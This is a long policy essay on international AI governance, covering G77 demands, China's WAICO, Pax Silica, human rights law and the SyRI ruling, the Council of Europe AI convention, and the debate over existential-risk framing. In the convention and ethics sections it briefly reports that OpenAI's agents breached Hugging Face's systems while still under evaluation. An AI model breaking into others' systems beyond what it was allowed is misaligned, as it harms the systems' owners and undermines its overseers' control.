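The bloc also wants a place in the bodies that write technical standards. It worries that rules meant to make national systems compatible will become requirements many countries lack the capacity to meet. Attending these bodies' meetings can matter more than giving speeches at the UN. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* quotes Arnaud Taddei, who chairs a cybersecurity standards group at the ITU, on how China prepares for them: "they have planned it, they have organized themselves." A ministry with two AI specialists can hardly prepare for the meetings in this way.

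All of this needs money, but the bloc asks for surprisingly little. In Geneva it called for "innovative voluntary financing options", a phrase from a report by the Secretary-General, which would leave donors with no obligation to contribute. At the earlier consultations in April, the G77 had to ask for travel support so that developing countries could attend. In May it complained that none of the Dialogue's proposed themes covered AI's environmental impacts, including the energy and water that data centres use and the mining for their hardware. It does not want the Global South to bear a disproportionate share of these impacts.

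Some developing countries can provide some of the items on the list themselves. Modi told the New Delhi summit that India had 38,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and would install 24,000 more within six months. The government offers computing power to start-ups at low rates and has shared more than 7,500 datasets and 270 models as a national resource. At the same summit, according to Digital Watch, Guyana's president asked for help in making officials in low-capacity countries aware of what AI can do. India may want chips, markets and a say in standards, while a country in Guyana's position needs advice first. Both countries belong to the G77, so a joint statement has to cover both sets of needs.

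### Where they disagree

The G77 often avoids choosing between national sovereignty and shared rules. It insists on "full respect for national sovereignty" and says that no single model of AI governance fits everyone. It also says that voluntary approaches are not enough for systemic risks, and wants stronger ways to hold technology companies accountable. These positions are consistent if the rules are firm for companies and flexible for states. But most of the companies are American or Chinese, so firm rules would need the cooperation of the US or Chinese government, and both guard their own sovereignty closely.

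Concern for sovereignty also affects views on who should take part. In June 2025 the G77 said it could not support the draft then under negotiation for the Panel and the Dialogue. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) describes the bloc's position as centred on the primacy of member states, with limited room for civil society and others. In CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, Caroli and Mande find a related split over expertise. Many developing-country governments stressed the right of states to shape the Panel, while many Western ones preferred a merit-based process run by experts. Governments can therefore favour inclusion among states while seeking to limit the role of everyone else.

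The G77 is similarly cautious about human rights. In response to the Dialogue's theme of protecting and promoting them, one of four, it said that countries must develop and use AI "in line with international law", which includes human rights law but also the principle that states should not interfere in one another's affairs. The bloc ended the same speech with a wish for AI that "respects human rights", and it has objected to AI for surveillance and manipulation, so it was not rejecting human rights. Lula went further in New Delhi and tied the regulation of big technology companies directly to human rights. The G77 speaks for Brazil as well as Cuba and Iran, so its joint wording reflects what all of them will accept rather than everything some of them want.

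India and Brazil also differ on where to work on AI governance. Lula wants other forums to feed into the UN, but India put its effort into a summit. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the New Delhi declaration of 19 February: 90 states, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The United States and China both endorsed it, and it would have been hard to get both to support any recent AI text at the UN. The United States had declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier.

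The trade-off was a text that commits participants to very little. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. Participants "take note" of a charter on spreading access to AI resources and of several platforms for sharing tools and examples, but nobody has to supply anything. They refer to national sovereignty and security, but not to human rights or the United Nations. Only 12 of Africa's 54 states endorsed the text, though that is more than the six in the Advisory Body's count of earlier initiatives. This suggests that holding a summit in a developing country is not enough to make it universal.

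Access to models causes a further split. The G77 objects to "measures that restrict technology flows", which must in practice include export controls on chips and models. Countries can get around such measures by using open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The best of these are now Chinese, and officials from developing countries differ on how far to trust them. Capelouto found that many people in Geneva were wary of models with undisclosed training data and a pro-Beijing slant on sensitive subjects. Tanzania's ICT Commission is working on a national model that start-ups can build on, together with either Chinese or American models. Cameroon is piloting a small model for its civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

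Modi asked in New Delhi for a "glass box", meaning safety rules that people can see and verify. Open weights alone don't provide this, because a developer can publish a model without disclosing its data and testing. Open weights also let users remove a model's restrictions, which is welcome if the restriction is censorship but much less so if it is a safeguard against misuse. The G77 asks for both open access and safe systems, and has not said what it would do when the two conflict.

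### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China is both a member of the coalition and a supplier. It co-sponsors joint positions with the G77, and CSIS reports that it warned the UN Security Council in September 2025 that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". At the same meeting, its vice foreign minister attacked "artificially imposed technological barriers", a clear reference to American export controls. China and Zambia also co-chair a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, which has eighty countries and UN entities as members, according to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026).

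In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva Dialogue opened. Guterres attended the signing. Eight more countries signed by the end of the month. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37, among them Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. India is not on the list, and neither is any country in Western Europe or North America.

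WAICO will have a council of members to make decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai to carry them out. Its stated priorities are capacity-building, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and helping the UN implement the Global Digital Compact. Any state may join. WAICO is not yet fully operational. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported in November that China was the first of the founding members, then numbering 38, to approve the agreement at home.

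The resources offered so far are small. China's president, Xi Jinping, promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). If China divided the places evenly among G77 members, each could send seven or eight people a year. Xi also promised AI centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová calls WAICO mostly a "container" for activities that China already carried out with individual countries. At a closed Brookings discussion in July, some participants suggested that China had done more to build capacity by releasing open models than through its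 diplomatic commitments.

### Whose interests does inclusion serve?

China's enthusiasm for "inclusion" has led critics to suspect that it is a cover for Chinese influence. Basu argues that Beijing sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control and hopes the Global South will endorse this. Universal forums suit this aim because governments vote in them, and China can win governments' support with training and cheap technology. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, adds in the CEIAS collection that WAICO can be effective without replacing any existing body. Institutions train officials, convene governments and set standards, and over time these activities shape what people regard as normal. For example, an official who learns AI regulation in Shanghai may bring home Chinese assumptions about what information the state is entitled to see.

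The critics are probably right about China's motives, but a sponsor's self-interest isn't enough to discredit an arrangement. Basu himself observes that the United States shaped internet governance both to reflect democratic values and to benefit Western companies. Experts in Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* expect WAICO might do both. Asia Times argues that countries long used to taking rules from others should engage with an invitation to help write them, even one from Beijing, and then judge it by what China delivers.

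Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had neither explicitly endorsed China's AI diplomacy nor backed its proposed institution, though they used its products and attended its seminars. In July, more than 30 governments signed up to that institution, WAICO, but signing required little of them and most G77 members stayed out. Brazil fits Basu's broader point that these governments take what is useful from China and also see value in human rights safeguards. Lula's government joined WAICO five months after he had said that no such body could replace the UN.

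The objection is strongest where China and the other governments already agree. Chinese influence is not needed to explain the G77's preference for state control of the process, since many governments have their own reasons for excluding critics. Nor is it needed to explain the group's dislike of technology barriers, especially after the American controls of June 2026. In both cases, China amplifies a view that its partners hold anyway. This weakens the charge of manipulation, but it would not reassure an activist in one of those countries, for whom the outcome is much the same.

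The charge also applies better to WAICO than to the UN. China has one vote in the General Assembly, like every other member, and other states can outvote it or weaken its drafts. It founded WAICO, hosts it in Shanghai, and is by far the largest AI power among its members. A government that fears Chinese dominance therefore has a reason to keep the UN strong.

### States that join both sides

Governments are also careful not to rely on any one forum or patron. El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue, is the clearest case. At a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, less than two weeks before the Dialogue opened, it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals among trusted partners. El Salvador's ambassador to the United States spoke of technological development and investment, according to the Salvadoran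 outlet Dinero. Estonia, the other co-chair's country, became an observer in the group on 25 June (Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Tsahkna*, 2026).

Costa Rica, which together with Spain had led the UN negotiations on the Panel and the Dialogue, joined Pax Silica at the same summit. India had joined on 20 February, as Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports, one day after the New Delhi declaration. Kazakhstan joined the widest range of initiatives, endorsing the New Delhi declaration in February, joining Pax Silica in June and signing the WAICO agreement in July.

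None of this is necessarily hypocritical. The UN offers a small state a vote and some standing, but no chips. The United States can offer a place in the supply chain, and China offers training and models that cost little to run. A government that wants all of these has no reason to choose until someone forces it to. Hedging in this way makes it hard to describe developing countries as clients of China. It also weakens their claim that AI governance belongs at the UN, because they are helping to build the exclusive arrangements they criticise there. A G77 member inside Pax Silica may even come to benefit from barriers that the bloc opposes.

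Pax Silica may not protect its members from dependence either. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* is positive about its prospects but reports that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Its first call for funding was for an expected three agreements of $1 million to $50 million each, beginning with a pilot in Panama's ports. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that after the American hold on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, many signatories were asking for reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

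## Human rights law as the common standard

Governments that join several forums at once still have to decide what rules those forums should apply. Human rights lawyers argue that states should start from the law they have already accepted. The Advisory Body agreed and included human rights law in one of its five guiding principles. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, wrote in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that rights must be "central, not peripheral".

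This version of the inclusion-first view is about people, whereas the G77's is mostly about states. A government can have a full seat at the UN and still use AI to spy on its own citizens. Human rights law is one of the few parts of international law that gives those citizens a claim against their government.

### The treaties and the committees

International human rights law sets out what a state owes the people under its authority. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a statement of principles. In 1966 it adopted two treaties that turned most of the Declaration into binding law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to immediately guarantee rights such as life, privacy, free expression and a fair trial. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires states to realise rights to work,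 health, education and the benefits of science step by step, as far as their resources allow. More than 170 states are party to each. Other treaties deal with racial discrimination, torture, and the rights of women, children and disabled people.

A committee of independent experts, called a treaty body, oversees each treaty. It questions governments about their records and publishes interpretations of the treaty, known as general comments. It can also hear complaints from individuals if their state has accepted the procedure. Governments vary in how seriously they take its conclusions, and it cannot force them to comply. Europe, the Americas and Africa also have human rights courts, whose judgments bind states that have accepted their jurisdiction.

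Advocates prefer human rights law to new ethical principles. The Advisory Body found that hundreds of guides and frameworks on AI already exist. A company that promises "fairness" can choose what the word means, but a government facing a discrimination claim is judged by definitions that judges and committees have developed over decades. CCG Delhi, a technology law centre at India's National Law University Delhi, and the Global Network Initiative jointly argued to the UN in May 2026 that the human rights framework lets people state commitments coherently and then examine them critically.

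### How the test works: the SyRI case

Most human rights are not absolute. A state may restrict privacy or free expression, but only if the restriction satisfies three conditions. It must have a basis in law that people can find and understand (legality). It must serve a legitimate aim and meet a real need (necessity). The harm to the right must be in proportion to the gain, and the state should not use a harsh measure where a milder one would work (proportionality). Courts divide these steps differently but ask much the same questions.

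A Dutch case from 2020 shows how the test works on an automated system. From 2014, Dutch law allowed the government to use SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Public agencies pooled their records on people in up to 17 categories, such as work, tax, property and housing. A secret risk model added points for each suspicious indicator, and staff reviewed the people whose total passed a cut-off. The minister could then issue a "risk report", meaning that a person was worth investigating, and keep it for up to two years, and nobody had to tell the person.

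A coalition of civil society groups sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them. Philip Alston, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, sent the court a brief warning of threats to human rights "in particular for the poorest in society", according to the American Society of International Law.

In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court applied the right to private life in Article 8 of the Convention, a regional treaty. The court left the question of legality open because the law failed at a later step. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing need. The state had put welfare fraud at between half a billion and one billion euros, and the claimants did not contest the figure. They argued that the system had caught hardly anyone, but the court did not require the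 state to prove beforehand that SyRI worked.

The law failed on proportionality. The government had kept the risk model secret so that people could not change their behaviour to avoid detection. As a result, the judges couldn't check whether the model was valid, and a person could hardly contest a risk report. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that the system would make links based on poverty or an immigrant background. They also found it hard to imagine any personal data that agencies could not feed into SyRI, and no independent body reviewed a project in advance to see whether it needed so much data.

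The state described SyRI as a simple decision tree, while the claimants suspected that it used deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. The judges could not verify the state's account. They assumed in the state's favour that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, and still ruled against the state. By their reasoning, a court can find that a government has failed to justify using a model without understanding how the model works. That reasoning carries over well to modern AI, which even its developers cannot fully explain.

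The victory was limited, because the judges refused to order the state to disclose the risk model or destroy the data, and they left in place a neighbouring provision that lets agencies exchange data. The case took almost two years, and the law had been in force for six years by the time of the ruling. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, so the ruling is final.

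The result also depended on the Dutch constitution, under which judges must refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with a binding treaty right. Judges in many other countries lack that power. The civil and political covenant protects privacy in similar terms, and its treaty body applies a similar test, but a complainant who wins gets an opinion rather than an enforceable judgment.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

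UNESCO's member states wrote much the same test into their 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics. Any limit on human rights must have a lawful basis and be "reasonable, necessary and proportionate". Anyone who chooses to use AI should be able to show that the method suits a legitimate aim, does not violate human rights and is based on sound science.

UNESCO bases the text on four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies. It derives ten principles from them, including privacy, human oversight and explainability, and lists eleven areas for government policy. Under these principles, governments and companies should not use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their general behaviour. As a rule, they should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI. People should be able to learn the reasons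 for a decision that affects their rights and to ask a named member of staff to correct it, which the people in SyRI's files could not do.

The first policy area is ethical impact assessment. Before a public agency uses an AI system, it should work out whom the system could harm and how to prevent that harm, and it should keep checking afterwards. Member states also agreed to encourage companies and universities to develop such assessments. UNESCO separately helps governments assess how ready they are to apply the Recommendation.

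The Recommendation covers AI in far more detail than the covenants do but has much less legal force. States apply it voluntarily, so a government that runs a mass surveillance system can endorse the text and keep the system. Judges and legislators can still use it to work out what proportionality means for an algorithm.

UNESCO is also about to lose the United States, a member state that matters a great deal for AI. The United States was not a member when UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation, and it rejoined in 2023. It will leave again on 31 December 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025).

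### What companies owe

Human rights treaties bind states, but private companies build nearly all frontier AI. The UN's main response is the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states, endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, even if the local government does not, and victims should be able to get a remedy from either.

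To meet their responsibility, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, which means finding out how their work could harm people, acting to prevent that harm, tracking whether the action succeeds and reporting on what they did. For example, a company that sells software for sorting job applications would test it for bias against women before release, check its results in use, and help compensate applicants whom it wrongly rejected.

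The Principles use the word "responsibility" deliberately. They created no new legal obligations, and a company that ignores them breaks no international law. A government can make due diligence compulsory under its own law, as France did for its largest companies in 2017. IHRB wants something similar for AI, with compulsory disclosure of risks before release, independent audits and structured attempts to make systems misbehave. It warns that an international arrangement will lack credibility if it has no answer to companies that refuse to take part.

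Human rights law reaches companies only through a state that is willing to act, so the objection that it misses them is half right. The Dutch judges could stop SyRI because the government ran it. If a private firm had sold the same risk scores to landlords, the claimants would have needed a data protection or discrimination statute to challenge it.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has gone furthest in turning these ideas into a treaty on AI. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024 and describes it as the first binding international treaty in the field (Council of Europe, 2024).

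States that join must keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must repeatedly assess how severe and how probable harm is over a system's life, and consider banning uses incompatible with human rights. People whose rights a system could significantly affect must have a way to complain and enough information to contest its decisions. The Dutch government could hardly have run SyRI as it did under these rules.

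The convention is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect at least three months after meeting that requirement. It still needs at least four more, including three from member states because the EU is not one, so it cannot take effect before 2027.

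The treaty's drafters wanted a "globally applicable legal framework", but its membership looks much like that of the small groups that the Advisory Body criticised. The Council of Europe says eleven non-member states helped negotiate it, none of them African. No African state has signed, and Uruguay is the only Latin American signatory. Countries that did not take part in the negotiations can join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if every existing party consents to inviting them, so a single party could keep out Kenya, for instance.

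The exemptions have drawn the most criticism. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a legal commentary in Opinio Juris, calls this a "blanket exemption". Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she questioned whether anyone could enforce them. The treaty excludes national defence altogether. The European Commission (2025) traces that exclusion to the Council of Europe's statute, so the negotiators probably had little choice.

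A less noticed exemption may matter more for frontier risk. The convention does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Dangerous behaviour can appear before release. OpenAI was still evaluating its agents when they breached Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026. A test that can lead to a break-in to other people's computers should count as one that could interfere with their rights. But the developer will usually judge that risk before the test, when it is harder to see.

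The rules for companies vary from party to party. Each party declares whether it will apply the convention's obligations to private firms directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply them in full and the EU will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures without naming any. No international court hears complaints under the convention. Parties must set up independent oversight at home and report to one another, with the first report due within two years of joining.

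### The right to share in the benefits of science

Most of the rights discussed so far protect people from AI. Article 15 of the economic and social covenant also gives them a claim to the benefits of AI, because it recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". In its General Comment No. 25 of 2020, the covenant's treaty body, the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, interpreted these benefits to include scientific knowledge as well as products such as vaccines. The Committee also thinks people must be able to take part in science.

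This right links the lawyers' and developing countries' versions of the inclusion-first view. If access to AI is a benefit of science, then governments that ask for it are relying on an obligation, not just appealing for generosity. The covenant supports them to some extent, since its parties must work towards its rights both alone and through "international assistance and co-operation". In UNESCO's Recommendation, member states went a little further and gave the most technologically advanced countries "a responsibility of solidarity with the least advanced".

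In practice the right is weaker than it sounds. Individuals hold it mainly against their own state. A student in Nairobi can argue that Kenya should bring AI into its universities as its resources allow, but she cannot require an American company to open its models to her. Richer states have a duty to help, but with no set amount or deadline. An AI company might also try to invoke Article 15's protection of authors' interests in their own work, although the Committee distinguishes those interests from ordinary corporate intellectual property.

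The right also has limits when a model is dangerous. The Committee wants states to take precautions where a technology might do serious and irreversible harm, even if scientists are not yet certain that it will. A government could therefore withhold a model that helps people make biological weapons and still comply with Article 15, but withholding one that translates medical advice would be harder to justify.

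### What binds the United States and China

The two countries with the most advanced AI have each left a large hole in their commitments.

| Instrument | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Civil and political covenant | Party since 1992 | Signed in 1998, not ratified |
| Economic and social covenant | Signed in 1977, not ratified | Party since 2001 |
| UNESCO Recommendation (voluntary) | Outside UNESCO in 2021; leaving again at the end of 2026 | Member of UNESCO |
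| Council of Europe convention (not yet in force) | Signed in 2024, not ratified | Not signed; would need an invitation |

These gaps are a particular problem for governing AI. The United States has many of the leading AI companies but has not ratified the covenant that contains the right to science. China has ratified that covenant but not the one that protects privacy and free expression, the rights that AI surveillance and censorship threaten most.

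Defenders of the approach can point out that both countries have ratified the treaties against racial discrimination and torture, and that some of the Universal Declaration has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign anything. A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must also avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it no longer intends to ratify. These arguments help with a flagrant abuse, such as a policing system that singles out an ethnic minority, but much less with a dispute over who may use a model or how much data a chatbot may keep.

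Enforcement is a problem even where a country has ratified a covenant. Neither the United States nor China lets individuals complain to the treaty bodies of the two covenants. The United States ratified the civil and political covenant on the understanding that people could not rely on it directly in American courts, so a case like SyRI would have to rest on domestic law there. Axios reports that the United States has also withdrawn from the Human Rights Council.

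Advocates reply that the alternatives are even weaker. Nobody can sue over a breach of a company's ethics code, and the UN's Global Dialogue cannot issue rulings. Human rights law does have real force in countries with independent courts, but it is weakest where the government controls the courts, and those governments are also the most likely to use AI against their critics.

### Uncertain harm to everyone

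Human rights law seems to suit cases with a known victim and a proven complaint. An AI catastrophe has no victims yet, and nobody knows how likely one is, so people who worry mainly about frontier risk may think human rights law has little to offer them.

The SyRI case is a partial counterexample. The judges ruled the two individual claimants' cases inadmissible. They found for the organisations because of the risk of discrimination and abuse, without needing proof that the system had harmed any particular person.

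In General Comment No. 36 (2018), the Human Rights Committee, the treaty body for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, interprets the right to life as requiring states to act against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. A state can violate this duty even if nobody dies. Due diligence requires the state to take reasonable measures that don't place a disproportionate burden on it, but it doesn't have to guarantee success.

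The Committee extends a state's duty to cover companies on its territory whose activities have a direct and foreseeable effect on lives abroad. On this reading, the United States owes people in Nairobi some care over what American AI companies build. The American government has long rejected such readings and maintains that the covenant protects only people who are both within a state's territory and under its jurisdiction.

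The European Court of Human Rights has also applied the right to life under scientific uncertainty. *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy*, decided in January 2025, concerned decades of illegal waste dumping and burning near Naples. Nobody could establish exactly how the pollution had affected each resident, but the court held that this did not excuse the authorities, who had known of the danger for years. In a 2024 climate case against Switzerland, the court let an association challenge the government's inadequate policy but rejected the complaints of four individual women because they were not especially affected.

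In both cases, though, scientists could measure the danger, whereas researchers disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. A government could therefore argue that such an event was not reasonably foreseeable. That argument becomes harder to make as official evidence accumulates. The Scientific Panel warned every UN member in its brief on the Hugging Face breach, and a government that ignored the warning would struggle to claim later that it did not know of the risk. The Panel may not tell governments what to do, but its findings could help establish what they should have known.

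Standards for corporate due diligence also support attention to catastrophic risks. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe, judged by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be remedied. A catastrophe would rank at the top on all three criteria, and the UN human rights office advises companies not to neglect a severe harm just because it is improbable. IHRB accordingly lists loss of control among the dangers of unsafe AI. CCG Delhi and the Global Network Initiative asked the Dialogue to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" and give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. Their preference may be sound, but it does not follow from human rights law, which also protects life.

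The main weakness of human rights law is that it sets no threshold for acceptable risk. It requires reasonable measures but does not specify what tests a model must pass, or whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is acceptable. Courts usually decide such questions after the harm has occurred, by comparing what a government did with what it knew and with accepted practice elsewhere. There is little accepted practice for frontier AI, and a judgment would be useless after a large enough disaster. Governments would still need technical standards and someone with the power to stop a release.

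The same law limits what governments may do in the name of safety. Suppose a government secretly scanned every conversation with a chatbot for signs that someone was building a weapon. Its aim would be stronger than the Dutch government's, but it would have the same reason for secrecy, since people who knew how the filter worked could evade it. It would also face the same questions about mistakes, bias and how much data it collected. The Hague judges indicated that other safeguards could make up for secrecy, so giving an independent reviewer full access to the filter might be enough.

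## The AI ethics critique: present harms and who defines risk

The Dutch government had already used SyRI on its poorer districts when people challenged the system. AI ethics researchers mostly work on cases like this one. Many think that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention and money away from people AI already harms, and they want those people to have a say in which risks governments address.

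The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper critical of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, replying that the harms of AI are "real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations". The statement came from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded to do research independently of the big technology companies. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

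### Harms that need no forecast

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters. A facial recognition system had searched 49 million photos and matched his driving licence to a frame from a video of a theft. The detectives admitted their mistake only when Williams held the printed frame next to his face. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna also describe the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom police held for eleven hours in 2023 after a similar match. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the thief in the footage was not visibly pregnant. She began having contractions in custody. Williams and Woodruff are Black, as are most people known to have been wrongly matched.

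Some harms come from ordinary consumer products. Apps that "undress" a person in a photo let school students make sexual deepfakes of their classmates in a few clicks. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender say that 99 per cent of deepfakes show women. Other harms occur while companies are building a model, when gig workers label violent and abusive material so that the finished system can avoid producing it. Hanna and Bender call this "repetitive and often traumatic labor" and argue that these workers face a global race to the bottom on pay.

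Languages and cultures can lose out more gradually. Five civil society coalitions point out in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that the 2.2 billion people still offline are largely missing from AI training data. Developers increasingly train new models on the output of older ones, so the gap may grow even if those people later get online.

Governments can act on most of these harms without a theory of advanced AI. A police force can forbid arrests based only on a facial recognition match, whatever happens to AI in the next decade. When time and money are short, it is reasonable to deal first with harms that are certain, though this is less convincing if an uncertain harm would be far larger.

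Bender and Hanna go further and treat the danger of extinction as fantasy. Their essay also argued that language models cannot reason. That view is no longer tenable, and the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents makes it harder to dismiss loss of control. But Bender and Hanna's priorities don't depend on either claim. AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decisions, says it takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American think tank, likewise separates real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction.

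### Does talk of catastrophe distract the public?

The critics combine three claims: talk of catastrophe diverts attention from present harms, whoever defines the risks gains power, and affected people know about harms that experts miss. Researchers have tested only the first in direct experiments.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, PNAS) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years,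 or the size of their impact.

If catastrophe stories distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does.

| Study | Participants | Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability up 0.18 on a five-point scale |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Impact down 0.42 and likelihood up 0.36 on ten-point scales, neither significant after correction |
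| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability up 0.12 on a five-point scale; impact up 0.11 and likelihood up 0.07 on ten-point scales; none significant after correction |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, and a few would appear true by chance. The only result that supports the critics is the lower impact rating in May 2024, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction. It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one per category. The June figures imply that the headlines could have lowered the impact rating by about 0.2 points at most.

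Existential-risk headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but participants in the June study still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. In campaign research, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly found that warnings of extinction didn't mobilise the public for long, while people became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. These findings are fairly good evidence that a few alarming stories don't make ordinary people forget about discrimination or job losses.

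Some people who worry about catastrophe have drawn a broader conclusion than the experiments can support. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But the experiments measured how people responded to a handful of headlines, not to years of news coverage. The participants were also members of the public, whereas Hanna and Bender had warned mainly about "regulatory attention".

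Participants in the experiments can also give every harm a high rating, whereas institutions have limited time and money. A parliament that spends a month on rules for testing frontier models cannot spend that month on facial recognition, and a foundation can award the same grant only once. The experiments therefore cannot show whether talk of catastrophe has changed funding or legislation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same distinction between individual attitudes and institutional agendas.

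### Agendas and budgets

The argument that talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms rests mostly on history. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) observes that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 listed AI risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning that AI executives had signed that May, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. Within months, by Kayser-Bril's account, she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which asked for more research on the harm their products were already doing, though he thinks AI companies found it more useful to talk about harm that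 hadn't happened yet.

The sequence is suggestive, but ChatGPT was released between the earlier documents and von der Leyen's speech. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT brought interest and investment, which made people worry about where AI was heading. It also disputes the claim that hype leads to neglect of current harms, since more investment in AI need not stop anyone from addressing them.

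The AI Act is weak evidence that concern about extinction distracts from present harms. CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance*, from a global alliance of civil society groups, lists the Act's main gaps. Police may still use live facial recognition under certain conditions, emotion recognition remains legal in law enforcement and migration control, and national security is exempt. Governments had their own reasons to want those powers and would probably have asked for them even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

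The AI summits also fit the argument poorly, because by 2025 they had turned from frontier risk to investment. If something pushed present harms off the agenda in Paris that year, it was more likely interest in investment than concern about catastrophic risk. A better test would compare the grants and legislative time that work on present harms received before and after 2023 with an estimate of what it would otherwise have received. Without such a test, the institutional claim is plausible but unproven.

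### Who gets to define risk

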